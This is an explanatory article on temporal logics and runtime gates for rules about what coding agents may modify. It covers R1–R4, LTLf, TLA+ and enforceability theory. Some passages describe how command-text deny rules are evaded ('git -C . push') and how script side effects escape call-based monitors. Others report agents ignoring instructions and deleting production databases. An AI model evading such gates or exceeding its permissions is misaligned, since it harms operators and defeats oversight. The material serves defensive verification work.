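# Temporal specification languages for what software agents may modify, and their use in verifying agent behaviour

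## What is a temporal rule about what an agent may modify?

A temporal specification language is a formal notation for rules about the order of events while a system runs, such as a rule that one event never happens, or happens only after another. Computer scientists began using these notations in the late 1970s to prove programs correct. In the 2020s researchers applied them to software agents, which edit files, run commands and deploy code. These agents can do harm by taking ordinary steps in the wrong order.

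An agent here is a program that chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Today a language model usually chooses the actions. For example, a coding agent might be able to read, write and delete files, run commands, ask a human a question and deploy a service. It acts by issuing tool calls, each of which is a single request with a tool name and arguments, such as write(path, text). Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and returns a result, and the model then picks its next call. The trace is the ordered record of these actions and their results in one session, and a prefix is the part of the trace from its start up to some step. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give each action one position in the trace and fill in the result when the tool returns it.

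Here is a short session in which the agent fixes a billing bug.

| Step | Tool call | Result | Predicates true at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read(src/billing.py) | file contents | none |
| 2 | write(config/debug.yaml, "verbose: true") | done | edit, temporary change |
| 3 | write(src/billing.py, the fix) | done | edit |
| 4 | run(the test suite) | all tests pass | none |
| 5 | delete(tmp/report.csv) | done | deletion |
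| 6 | ask_human("Deploy billing?") | "approved" | approval |
| 7 | write(src/billing.py, one more tweak) | done | edit |
| 8 | deploy(billing) | live | deployment |

A predicate is a yes-or-no test on one step of the trace, such as "this call writes under /prod". Predicates reduce varied tool calls to the few facts that a rule mentions. Xiao and colleagues require software to compute each predicate deterministically from the action and the state of the session. Software can check whether a path starts with /prod, but nothing in a write call shows that the change is temporary. Suppose the team therefore declares every change to config/debug.yaml temporary until the agent restores the old contents.

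Four rules bind the agent:

- R1: never write under /prod.
- R2: never deploy unless a human has approved since the last edit.
- R3: every temporary change is reverted before the session ends.
- R4: at most five deletions per session.

The session above keeps R1 and R4. It breaks R2 because the tweak at step 7 came after the approval. If the session ends at step 8, it also breaks R3 because the debug setting is still on.

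### One action, the history, or the end

R1 concerns single actions. The path in a write call settles the question before the tool has touched anything, whatever the agent did earlier.

Checking R2, by contrast, requires remembering whether an approval has arrived since the last edit. The call deploy(billing) would have been allowed straight after the approval, but the identical call one edit later is a violation. Xiao and colleagues make the same point with refunds: a policy may cap the amount, which can be checked from the call alone, and may also demand prior approval, which depends on earlier actions. R4 also needs memory, in this case a count of deletions, because a sixth deletion looks just like a first one.

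The checker cannot give a final verdict on R3 until the session ends. The agent turned on verbose logging at step 2, but that was not yet a violation, since the agent might turn it off at step 3 or at step 300. The same is true at step 8. In the scheme of Xiao and colleagues, such a rule stays "active" while a trigger has had no response, and it fails only if the session ends without one.

The rules also interact. Restoring the debug file is an edit, so an agent that obtains approval, restores the file and then deploys has broken R2. It must restore the file either before it asks for approval or after it deploys.

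Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, separated safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. Lamport's main example was a pair of processes that pass messages through a buffer, where one safety property is that the sender never puts a message into a full buffer. An example of a liveness property is that a program eventually terminates. One can tell the two kinds apart by asking whether a violation is ever certain partway through a run. An agent that breaks a safety property does so at a particular step, and nothing it does later can undo the violation, whereas no prefix of a run can break a liveness property for good. R1, R2 and R4 are safety properties, and R3 is a liveness property in this informal sense.

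Some writers on agents use "safety property" more broadly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines it as any temporal-logic formula over an agent's actions and states, which would include R3. Lamport's narrower sense is more useful here because it identifies the violations that a checker can detect as they happen.

An agent that does nothing satisfies all four rules, including R3, because it leaves nothing to revert. Dantas and colleagues therefore measure success by the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking any rule.

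### Where the rule lives

Many teams write their rules in plain language, in a file that the agent reads when a session starts, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of such files, 98.2% of instruction sets contain at least one rule, and in 79.3% of repositories some rules govern the agent's own behaviour as well as the code. The main attraction of a prompt is that it can include any rule a person can phrase, so R1 to R4 could go into such a file as they are worded above.

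Writing a rule in an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md does not guarantee that an agent will follow it. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes the file's contents as "context, not enforced configuration" and warns that strict compliance is not assured, especially where instructions are vague or conflict. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared 2,053 instructions from public repositories with the commits that agents made there and found mean compliance of 59.8%. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) found that most leading agents produced working patches in 74.6% to 94.4% of runs but followed only 51.8% to 63.8% of the repository policies that applied.

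These averages don't reliably predict how often agents will follow any single rule. In the commit study, agents followed some instructions everywhere and the others nowhere. Most rules in such files also concern code conventions, building and workflow, so the figures don't show how often an agent would ignore a flat prohibition like R1. Agents do sometimes ignore such prohibitions. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes three cases between July 2025 and April 2026, the last at the software company PocketOS, in which coding agents deleted production databases despite their instructions.

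A permission list is a firmer place for a rule than the agent's instructions. In Claude Code, a user can write allow, ask and deny rules for each tool. Anthropic stresses that the surrounding software, not the model, enforces these rules, so they still apply when an agent has forgotten or misread its instructions. The software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides. R1 fits this format well, as a rule that denies edits under /prod.

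The first of the list's two limits is that it matches the text of a call, while the harm comes from the call's effect. A rule that blocks commands beginning with "git push" does not block "git -C . push", which does the same thing. Anthropic says that a rule on shell commands "isn't a security boundary around the program" and recommends a sandbox, which restricts file and network access however the agent words its command.

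The other limit is that a permission rule names only a tool and a pattern, so it cannot refer to what happened earlier in the session. An ask rule on every deployment is a decent workaround for R2. The human then approves at the moment of deploying, which is necessarily after the last edit, but they are asked again even if they have only just said yes. R4 has no equally good workaround, because with an ask rule on every deletion the human would have to keep count. A permission list cannot enforce R3 at all, because it acts only when the agent makes a call, and R3 is violated when the agent never makes a required call.

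The remaining option is a formal specification, which states precisely the rules a trace must satisfy so that separate software can check them. Xiao and colleagues turn each rule into a small program that checks the trace without using a language model. The same trace always gets the same verdict, and a rule can refer to past events, a count or the end of the session, so all four rules can be written this way. Claude Code users could already run such a checker as a "hook", a command of their own that runs before each tool call and can block it whatever the model has decided.

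Moving rules out of the prompt seems to improve compliance, but still leaves it well short of complete. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a comparison by the makers of ContextCov, a system that converts the rules in AGENTS.md into checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% with the same rules in the prompt alone.

A checker for a formal specification relies on its predicates to detect changes, so if an agent makes a forbidden change to a file and the trace doesn't record it, the checker will wrongly report no violation. The checker also applies the rule as written, including any mistakes. Software can prevent a forbidden action, such as a deployment, by refusing it, but refusing actions can't bring about a required one, such as switching off a debug setting.

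### Specifying, verifying, monitoring, enforcing

People often use these four words interchangeably. Dantas and colleagues divide the field into specification, verification and enforcement, and R2 is a good example of why the division matters.

Writing R2 as a formula requires deciding exactly what it means. The English sentence leaves open whether deleting a source file counts as an edit, and whether an approval covers every service or only the one the agent asked about.

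Verifying R2 means finding out whether it holds, without changing anything. Dantas and colleagues allow for this before, during or after a run. Someone can examine the agent's plan beforehand, follow the session as it happens, or read the log afterwards. Monitoring is verification during the run. A monitor is a program that reads the trace step by step and reports whether a rule holds. In the example session, it would report a violation of R2 at step 8.

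Enforcing R2 means preventing the forbidden deployment. The monitor must therefore sit in front of the tools, where it can block an action before it takes effect. A monitor in that position is a gate. However accurate its check, a monitor that reads step 8 a second after the deployment cannot enforce R2, because the service is already live.

The same checker can be used online and offline. Xiao and colleagues run theirs online as a gate and offline to score recorded traces. They prove that for safety properties, as long as the environment has behaved as the rule assumes, a finished trace fails offline exactly when some prefix of it would have failed online. The proof does not extend to R3, because a session can violate R3 without any single step making the violation final. In the example, the gate correctly lets all eight steps through, and the offline check then correctly fails the session.

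### From proving programs to supervising agents

The logic behind such rules predates software agents. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, adapted a system of tense logic, which deals with "always" and "eventually", to reasoning about software. Earlier theories of correctness had mostly dealt with programs that take an input, compute and stop. Pnueli was interested in programs such as operating systems, which are meant to keep running and so can't be judged by a final output. He reduced correctness to two main notions. Invariance covers what holds throughout a run. Eventuality covers what must follow from something else, such as the system eventually granting a user's request. R3 is an eventuality rule because it requires that a temporary change eventually be reversed.

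Lamport's paper on safety and liveness appeared in the same year. It dealt with programs made of several processes running at once, whose steps can occur in far too many orders to test. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024), Lamport recalled finding his own method for proving liveness "complicated and ugly", and wrote that Pnueli's logic offered a better one. Lamport published a rigorous definition of safety in 1984. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider did the same for liveness in 1985, and proved that every correctness property combines a safety property and a liveness property. Manna and Pnueli's *Verification of Concurrent Programs* (1981) had already treated precedence as a separate class, alongside invariance and eventuality. Precedence rules say that one event must come before another, as R2 requires approval before deployment.

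All of this work assumed that the program was available to analyse. Pnueli's standard proof of an invariant uses induction to show that the property holds at the start and that every step the program can take preserves it, so the property holds in all possible runs.

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) applies this concern to software agents. Its example is a "softbot" that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. The paper proposes two constraints that closely resemble R1 and R3. "Dont-disturb" marks conditions that the agent must never upset, and it outranks the user's orders. "Restore" tells the agent to put things back by the time it has finished, unless the user's goal requires leaving them changed. Both use the state of the world at the moment of the order as their baseline, so the agent need not undo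 earlier changes made by others. The softbot's planner tested each action against the constraints before adding it to the plan. If a command would delete an unarchived paper, the planner had to archive the file first or look for another way to meet the goal.

Weld and Etzioni considered a general temporal logic but rejected it because proving each action harmless would have taken the agent too much computation. Even their simpler scheme assumed that the agent knew the initial state completely, that every action had predictable effects, and that nothing else was changing the world.

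A coding agent built on a language model meets none of those conditions. It also has no planner that builds plans only from approved steps, and no manageable list of possible steps to which Pnueli's induction could be applied. Xiao and colleagues therefore leave the model alone and check what passes between it and its tools. As a result, the guarantee covers only the run being checked, rather than every run the program could have. Pnueli's operating systems were supposed to run forever, but an agent's session ends, so Xiao and colleagues write their rules in LTLf, a version of temporal logic for finite traces.

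## How is such a rule written in logic?

An LTLf formula combines predicates with the usual logical connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if, then") and a few operators that refer to other steps of the trace. A formula can be true at some steps and false at others. For example, "deploy" is true at each step where the agent deploys and false at every other step. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 1.

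De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, set out the definitions that Xiao and colleagues build on. Let φ and ψ be any two formulas, and let the trace have n steps. At step i:

- **X φ** ("next") is true if i < n and φ is true at step i + 1.
- **F φ** ("eventually") is true if φ is true at some step from i to n.
- **G φ** ("always") is true if φ is true at every step from i to n.
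- **φ U ψ** ("until") is true if ψ is true at some step j from i to n, and φ is true at every step from i up to, but not including, j.

X and U are the only basic temporal operators. F φ is short for "true U φ", and G φ is short for ¬F¬φ. De Giacomo and Vardi count steps from 0. The list above counts from 1, as does *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells* (2025), a paper on business processes. Each step in that paper is exactly one event, but a step of an agent's trace can make several predicates true. For example, writing the debug file is both an edit and a temporary change.

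R1, which bans writes under /prod, becomes

G ¬write_prod

where write_prod is true at a step if the agent calls write with a path under /prod. One such step anywhere makes the formula false. The predicate needs a careful definition. In the rule language of Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks*, for instance, a predicate can test whether a path contains a given piece of text. A test for "/prod" would also match /home/products.

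### What changes when traces end

Pnueli's logic described infinite runs, in which every step has a next step. On a finite trace, X approve and X ¬approve are both false at the last step, because X requires a next step.

The rule G(deploy → X smoke_test) requires a smoke test, a quick check that the service works, straight after every deployment. A session that ends on a deployment violates this rule because X requires a next step. The weak next operator, WX φ, is short for ¬X¬φ and is true at the last step whatever φ is. If the rule used WX instead of X, the agent could deploy and stop. Xiao and colleagues use the strict X, as do Elkoussy and Perez (2026) in *AgentLTL*, a rule language for agents. *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (2026) also defines weak versions, because they still have a clear meaning when the observed behaviour is too short.

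R3, which requires the agent to revert temporary changes, becomes

G(temp → F revert)

At each step with a temporary change, the formula requires a revert at that step or later. Allowing the same step matters if temp counts every write to config/debug.yaml as temporary, because the agent has to write to that file to restore it. The restoring call then makes both temp and revert true, which satisfies F revert at that step. If the team had written X F revert instead, every restoration would have required another one after it, and no session that wrote to the file could have passed.

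Some formulas that differ on infinite traces also become equivalent on finite ones. Let "clean" be true whenever the debug file has its original contents. Over an infinite run, G F clean means that the file has its original contents infinitely often, and F G clean means that from some point on it always has them. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite trace both mean only that the last step is clean. This is a reasonable way to write R3, but it refers to the file's contents rather than to the agent's calls.

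### Counting deletions

R4 limits deletions, and the short way to write it uses a counter:

G(deletions ≤ 5)

Software outside the logic counts the deletions and compares the total with 5, and the formula uses only the true-or-false result. Xiao and colleagues write a limit of two transfers in the same way. Their gate includes a proposed call in the count when checking it, and subtracts it again if the call is rejected. A sixth deletion is therefore blocked before it happens, and the agent can continue with the count at five.

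LTLf can express the same limit without a counter, by ruling out six deletions in a row with anything in between:

¬F(delete ∧ X F(delete ∧ X F(delete ∧ X F(delete ∧ X F(delete ∧ X F delete)))))

A limit of 500 would need about a hundred times as many nested operators. No LTLf formula of any length can express some kinds of counting, such as De Giacomo and Vardi's example of whether a trace has an even number of steps. The same problem would affect a version of R3 in which one command toggles maintenance mode on and off. The agent has restored the original setting if it has run the command an even number of times, and no LTLf formula over "toggle" alone can test that. One can keep a counter outside the formula, or use LDLf, De Giacomo and Vardi's extension of LTLf with regular expressions. Deciding whether any trace could satisfy a formula is PSPACE-complete in both LTLf and LDLf.

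### Looking back

R2 is about the past: at the moment of deployment, has a human approved since the last edit? Two more operators make it easy to write. At step i:

- **Y φ** ("previously", or "yesterday") is true if i > 1 and φ was true at step i − 1.
- **φ S ψ** ("since") is true if ψ was true at some step k from 1 to i, and φ has been true at every step after k, up to and including i.

These mirror X and U. De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues (2020), in *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, illustrate S with a robot that has stayed in clean areas since its decontamination. R2 has the same form:

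G(deploy → (¬edit S approve))

Here the predicate "approve" must be true only when the human answers yes. If it tested only whether the agent had called ask_human, it would also be true when the human refused.

To evaluate S by hand, it helps to notice that φ S ψ is true at a step in just two cases. Either ψ is true there, or φ is true there and φ S ψ was already true one step earlier. One can therefore fill in the column for ¬edit S approve from top to bottom, looking back only one row at a time. (A monitor can do the same with a single remembered bit.) Take a session in which the agent edits, obtains approval, deploys, edits again and deploys again:

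| Step | Action | ¬edit S approve | deploy → (¬edit S approve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | edit | false: no approval yet | true: no deployment |
| 2 | approve | true: approval at this step | true: no deployment |
| 3 | deploy | true: no edit since step 2 | true |
| 4 | edit | false: this edit cancels the approval | true: no deployment |
| 5 | deploy | false: no approval since step 4 | **false** |

The G in front requires the last column to be true in every row, so the session violates R2 at step 5.

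A weaker rule would require only that no deployment come before the first approval. Xiao and colleagues use a formula of this kind for "refund only after a policy check", and for deployments it would be (¬deploy U approve) ∨ G ¬deploy. The session in the table satisfies this formula because the approval at step 2 covers every later deployment, however much the agent edits. That may be enough for checking whether a customer qualifies for refunds, but it is too weak for code that keeps changing.

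### One approval, two deployments

R2 also has a gap, because one approval permits any number of deployments until the next edit. In the trace approve, deploy, deploy, there are no edits, so ¬edit S approve is true at all three steps and both deployments pass. The formula matches the English rule here, since a human has approved since the last edit. But a reviewer who agreed to one release might be surprised that the agent could repeat it.

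To make each approval good for one deployment, a deployment has to cancel the approval just as an edit does:

G(deploy → Y((¬edit ∧ ¬deploy) S approve))

The Y is essential. Without it, the formula would test ¬deploy at the very step where the agent deploys, and every deployment would fail. With it, the test applies to the step before. On the trace approve, deploy, deploy:

- At step 1 the "since" part is true, because the approval happens there.
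- At step 2 the agent deploys. Y looks back to step 1, finds "true", and the deployment passes. The "since" part itself is now false, because this step is a deployment.
- At step 3 the agent deploys again. Y looks back to step 2, finds "false", and the rule fails.

Under the strict reading of Y, an agent whose first call in a session is a deployment fails the rule, because Y is false at step 1. *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (2025) defines both the strict operator and a weak version. The weak version is true at step 1 whatever formula it is applied to, so it would allow that deployment.

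De Giacomo and colleagues use almost the same formula for bus tickets: every time you take the bus, you must have bought a new ticket beforehand. They also give a version with future operators only. For deployments, such a version could be

(¬deploy W approve) ∧ G((edit ∨ deploy) → WX(¬deploy W approve))

where φ W ψ ("weak until") is like φ U ψ, except that ψ need never happen as long as φ stays true to the end. In words, the agent may not deploy before the first approval, and after every edit or deployment it may not deploy again before another approval. This forbids exactly the same traces, given that an approval is never also an edit or a deployment, but it is harder to read. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that past and future operators can express the same rules. Translating between them is another matter: by the best known bounds, a past formula can become triple-exponentially longer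 in the worst case. It therefore makes sense to write a rule about history with past operators from the start.

The repaired rule is stricter than the English sentence and may be stricter than a team wants. If a deployment fails because the network is down, the agent has to ask again before retrying. The team could avoid this by replacing ¬deploy with ¬deployed, where "deployed" is true only if the tool reports success.

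Formulas of this kind cannot express that the agent is permitted to do something. De Giacomo and Vardi note that linear-time logics describe the runs that actually happen, not the ones that are possible. R2 can require approval before a deployment, but it cannot require that an approved deployment be available to the agent.

### Which file, which service, which person

The predicates so far carry no names, and R3 shows why that is a problem. Suppose the agent changes config/debug.yaml and config/cache.yaml temporarily and then restores only the debug file. At both temporary changes there is a revert still to come, so G(temp → F revert) is true although the cache setting is still wrong. What the team meant was

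∀f G(temp(f) → F revert(f))

or "for every file f, each temporary change to f has a revert of f at the same step or later". First-order temporal logic adds such variables, together with ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is"). *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) has an example from peer review, in which every reviewer reaches a deadline, the last step of the trace, with all of their submissions evaluated.

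Elkoussy and Perez check such rules by expansion. Their software collects the relevant values from the trace, such as the names of all files the agent opened, and substitutes each into the rule. With two files, the rule above becomes two ordinary LTLf formulas, and both must hold. If the trace contains no values of the right kind, a "for every" rule is true and a "there is" rule is false.

That works well for R3, since a file the agent never touched doesn't need reverting. It works less well for a rule such as "run the tests of every package before deploying". If the list of packages comes from the trace, it omits any package the agent forgot, and the rule can pass even though that package was never tested. The list has to come from somewhere else, such as the repository.

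R2 needs names too. An approval for the billing service should not cover the login service, and perhaps only a service's owner may approve its release:

∀s G(deploy(s) → Y((¬edit ∧ ¬deploy(s)) S ∃u (approve(u, s) ∧ owner(u, s))))

In this version, any edit still cancels every approval, but a deployment cancels only the approval for its own service. Because ∃u is inside the formula, a different owner may approve each deployment, whereas putting it at the front would require a single person to approve them all.

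Variables make some questions much harder. Checking a given trace remains simple because it contains finitely many values. But a team might also want to know whether its rules contradict each other, that is, whether no trace could satisfy them all. An algorithm can always decide this for rules in LTLf, but no algorithm can always do so for unrestricted first-order rules, because first-order logic is undecidable even without temporal operators.

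### Rules about actions and rules about state

R1 forbids the agent to make a certain kind of call. Its authors may have been thinking of an outcome instead, namely that production stays as it is. TLA+, the specification language that Lamport presented in *Specifying Systems* (2002), is suited to rules of that second sort:

□[prod' = prod]_vars

The box □ means the same as G. The variable prod stands for the contents of production before a step, and prod' for the contents after it, so prod' = prod means that the step leaves production unchanged. The brackets exempt steps that change none of the variables in the list vars. TLA+ requires them so that a specification stays true when other parts of a larger system change and this part does not. The exemption makes no difference in this formula as long as vars includes prod, because a step that changes no variable in vars then leaves production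 unchanged.

TLA+ calls a formula such as prod' = prod an "action", although it only compares two states. Stephan Merz (2026) explains in *Stuttering*, a reply on the TLA+ mailing list, that if two actions could each lead from one state to the same next state, there is no way of knowing which occurred. The formula therefore forbids any change to production, whoever makes it. A colleague who repairs an urgent fault during the session breaks the rule, and so does a scheduled job that rotates a log file under /prod. If deploying a service means copying files there, every deployment also breaks the rule, approved or not, which leaves no permitted deployments for R2 to regulate.

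Program verifiers use a third form, the frame condition, which lists what an operation may change and requires everything else to stay the same. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, puts this list in a "modifies" clause, and JML, a notation for annotating Java programs, uses the keyword "assignable". A frame condition for the coding agent might list src, config and tmp. R1 protects only the directory it mentions, whereas this frame condition protects every directory it doesn't list, including any created later.

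A frame condition covers one operation and whatever that operation calls. It does not cover changes that other people or programs make in the meantime. If one treats the agent's whole session as the operation, the three forms give different verdicts on the same events:

| Event during the session | G ¬write_prod | □[prod' = prod]_vars | Frame condition without /prod |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes new text to a file under /prod | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
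| The agent writes the text that is already there | forbidden | allowed | forbidden in Dafny, which checks each assignment |
| The agent runs a script that changes the file | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| A colleague changes the file | allowed | forbidden | not covered |

Frame conditions have a counterpart in temporal logic. De Giacomo and Vardi encode planning problems in LTLf with a "frame axiom" for each action, under which every fact outside the action's list of effects keeps its truth value whenever that action comes next. In their encoding, the axiom describes how the world works and is not a rule that an agent might break.

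What most teams want from R1 is probably that the agent leave production alone by any route, while colleagues remain free to change it. A state rule can express this if the state records who acted:

□[prod' ≠ prod → actor' ≠ "agent"]_vars

The rule is that whenever production changes, the agent is not the one who changed it. The state therefore needs a variable, "actor", that records who made the change. Lamport's note *Stuttering Steps* allows this, since a state may include variables for how the environment interacts with the system. Something outside the formula must set "actor" correctly and attribute a script's changes to the agent that launched it.

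Fu and colleagues measured how much it can matter to check the environment's state as well as the agent's tool calls. Their framework, RAS-Eval, tests agents on 800 attack tasks, and its rules can combine predicates on tool calls with predicates on the environment, such as whether a file exists at that moment. In one of their examples, an agent runs a harmless-looking script, audit.py, which creates a forbidden directory. A later cleanup step removes the directory, so the violation appears in neither the call log nor the final state.

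Fu and colleagues' rules detected that 93.8% of attacks had succeeded when the environment was observed throughout. The figure fell to 73.9% when only the final state was visible, and to 47.0% with tool-call events alone. The attacks were the same each time, so the weaker checks missed some of the successes. When the harmful code was inside a tool's implementation, rules on calls alone detected none of the attacks, although all of them had succeeded. The comparison is somewhat unfair to rules about calls, because Fu and colleagues took rules written for both kinds of predicate and deleted one kind. Someone who had only call events would have written different rules. Still, no rule about calls can detect a side effect when the call looks identical to a normal one.

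X also means something different in their traces, because Fu and colleagues record a call and its return as two events, whereas Xiao and colleagues give them one position. The smoke-test rule from earlier, G(deploy → X smoke_test), can be a sensible rule when a call and its return share a position, but it would fail after every deployment in RAS-Eval, because the event after a deploy call is its return.

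### Contracts

R2 depends on more than the agent, which decides when to edit and deploy. A human decides whether to approve, and colleagues may be changing the same code. In *The Temporal Logic of Actions*, Lamport wrote a system and its required properties in the same logic, so that "the system meets its specification" is a logical implication. The paper did not cover systems that interact with an outside environment, leaving them for later work. Assume-guarantee contracts are one way to specify such systems.

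A contract consists of an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must provide if the assumption is true. An agent fulfils the contract if each of its possible traces satisfies the implication assumption → guarantee, meaning that the trace either violates the assumption or satisfies the guarantee. Xiao and colleagues assign predicates about the agent's calls, their arguments and their counts to the agent, and predicates about tool results, user input, permissions and other agents' actions to the environment. The assumption may use only environment predicates, so an agent can't avoid the guarantee just by making a call that falsifies the assumption. The guarantee may use both kinds, as R2 must, because "approve" depends on the human's answer.

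Let outside_edit be true at a step if anyone other than the agent has changed the source code since the agent's previous step. A contract for R2 could then be:

- **Assumption:** G ¬outside_edit
- **Guarantee:** G(deploy → Y((¬edit ∧ ¬deploy) S approve))

If the agent edits the code after the approval and then deploys it, and nobody else touches the code, the assumption is true and the guarantee is false, so the agent has broken the contract. If a colleague instead merges a change after the approval and the agent then deploys, the approval still looks valid in the agent's own trace, but the assumption is false. Because the assumption is false, the agent has kept the contract, even though the deployed code includes a change that nobody approved.

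The implication can be too permissive, because once a colleague has edited anything, the agent may deploy without approval and still satisfy the whole contract. Xiao and colleagues' gate avoids this by treating a failed assumption as a reason to stop. It blocks the first action at which either part of the contract has permanently failed, and reports which part failed. In the case of the colleague's merge, it would stop the deployment and attribute the failure to the environment.

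The team could instead drop the assumption and write the guarantee so that outside edits cancel an approval, just as the agent's own edits do. The agent would then have to ask for approval again after a colleague's change. This is safer, but it is reasonable only if the agent can find out about the change.

An assumption also differs from the condition before the arrow in R2. That condition, "if the agent deploys", is part of the guarantee and triggers a duty during the run, whereas the assumption determines whether the guarantee applies at all. Xiao and colleagues therefore check that each contract is "compatible", meaning that at least one environment could satisfy its assumption. Without that check, a team could write an assumption that is never true, and every agent would fulfil the contract whatever it did.

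## Which rules can be enforced by watching an agent and stopping it?

A rule can be written as a formula and still be impossible for software to enforce. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes the limits of a monitor that checks each step of a program just before the program takes it, and terminates the program if the step would break the rule. Firewalls and the access checks in operating systems work this way. Schneider's monitor has information only about the steps themselves, so it cannot analyse the program's code or predict what the program will do next.

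Much the same applies to a gate in front of an agent's tools. Most such gates refuse a call and let the agent continue instead of ending the session. This makes little difference to the theory. Schneider notes that a monitor that can either notify the program of a violation or terminate it can enforce no more rules than one that can only terminate it.

### Three conditions

Schneider starts from a very broad notion of a policy, as any condition P on the set Π of executions that a program can produce. Let σ be an execution, σ[..i] its first i steps, and τσ the finite execution τ followed by σ. An enforceable policy has to meet three conditions:

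1. **The monitor observes only one execution.** Its verdict must therefore come from a test p on single executions, and a program satisfies the policy if all its executions pass: P(Π) ↔ ∀σ ∈ Π: p(σ). A policy of this form is called a property.
2. **The monitor cannot see the future.** Suppose τ fails the test but some continuation of τ would pass. The program might stop right after τ, so the monitor has to reject τ without waiting. The test must therefore never fail an execution and then pass a longer one: ¬p(τ) → ∀σ: ¬p(τσ).
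3. **The monitor must reject after finitely many steps.** Every execution that fails has a finite prefix that already fails: ¬p(σ) → ∃i: ¬p(σ[..i]).

Together these conditions imply that the permitted executions form a safety property in Lamport's formal sense. A set Γ of executions is a safety property if

σ ∉ Γ → ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ

or, in words, if every execution outside Γ has a prefix that no continuation can bring back into Γ. Condition 3 supplies the prefix, and condition 2 rules out the continuation.

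R1, R2 and R4 meet all three conditions. R3 fails the second because a session that stops after the temporary change violates R3, but the same session followed by a revert satisfies it. A monitor that rejected the shorter session would enforce a different rule, that the agent may never make a temporary change.

Schneider describes these monitors as "security automata", which consist of states and permitted moves between them. The best-known example enforces the rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in the state "no file read", where every step is allowed, and moves to the state "file read" when the program reads a file. This state has no move for a send, so if the program then tries to send a message, the monitor terminates it.

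R2 also needs two states. The automaton starts in "not approved", and each cell below gives the next state:

| Current state | edit | approve | deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| not approved | not approved | approved | no move: refuse |
| approved | not approved | approved | approved |

To make each approval good for one deployment only, one would change the last cell to "not approved". R1 needs a single state with no move for writes under /prod, and R4 needs six, for zero to five deletions. (Software can build such automata from formulas.)

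A gate that refuses every call also enforces R2, in the sense that no violation gets through. Schneider notes that a monitor for a stricter rule always enforces the weaker one too, but also forbids harmless executions. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) therefore also requires the gate to be transparent, meaning that it never blocks or alters a compliant session. Ray proves that a gate on tool calls can meet this requirement and enforce a rule exactly when the rule is a safety property that at least one session satisfies, and the gate has enough memory to recognise which prefixes are still good. The proof assumes that the predicates are always right and that the gate can block every action the rule mentions.

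### Actions that the gate cannot prevent

The second of those assumptions matters because, as Schneider had already warned, some safety properties are unenforceable. His example was a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a fixed number of seconds. This is a safety property because a violation is certain as soon as the time is up, but no monitor can enforce it, since none can stop time from passing. If the limit is a number of execution steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by terminating the program before the limit is exceeded. For a coding agent, the rule "roll back a failed deployment within ten minutes" has the same problem as the limit in seconds.

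Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, turned this warning into an exact condition. They divide actions into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and only-observable ones, such as a tick of the clock. A rule is enforceable if and only if every violating trace has a prefix that makes the violation final and does not end in an only-observable action. (There are two technical conditions as well: an algorithm must be able to recognise the good prefixes, and the empty trace must satisfy the rule.)

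One of their examples forbids logins for three time units after a failure. The monitor can enforce this rule because every violation happens at a login, which it can prevent, even though it can't prevent the failure or the passage of time. Another example requires a delivery within three time units of a request. The monitor can't enforce this rule because the violation happens at a clock tick, which it can observe but not prevent.

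The scheduled job that rotates a log file under /prod shows that whether a rule is enforceable depends on where the monitor sits. The agent's gate can refuse every call that R1 forbids, so it can enforce R1. The broader rule that production must not change, □[prod' = prod]_vars, is also a safety property, since a single change violates it whatever happens later. But the job does not go through the agent's gate, so the gate can observe the job's write but not refuse it, and cannot enforce the broader rule. A check in the production file system could refuse the job's write as well, so a team that wants the broader rule has to enforce it there.

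R3 also becomes a safety property if the trace records the end of the session as an event, because ending with the debug setting still on is then a final violation. The gate can enforce R3 as long as the agent can end a session only by calling a "finish" tool, which the gate blocks until the agent has restored the file. However, a crash or a lost connection can still end the session before the agent restores the file, and the gate cannot prevent this.

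The agent's gate can still react to events it cannot prevent. After the scheduled job writes to /prod, the gate could refuse all deployments until a human approves again, which is another form of the login rule. The gate must receive a report of the write before it allows or refuses a deployment. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026), a design for such a gate, therefore requires outside sources to report every relevant event before the gate admits the next action. For instance, the gate can check whether a release freeze is in force before it allows a release. An unreported event cannot trigger a halt, and whether real gates receive all the reports they need is a separate problem.

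An algorithm can check whether a team's rules are enforceable. Basin and colleagues show that this problem is PSPACE-complete for rules in linear temporal logic, the same class as deciding whether any trace can satisfy an LTLf formula. Adding time limits to the logic makes the problem EXPSPACE-complete, which is harder but still decidable.

### Holding actions back

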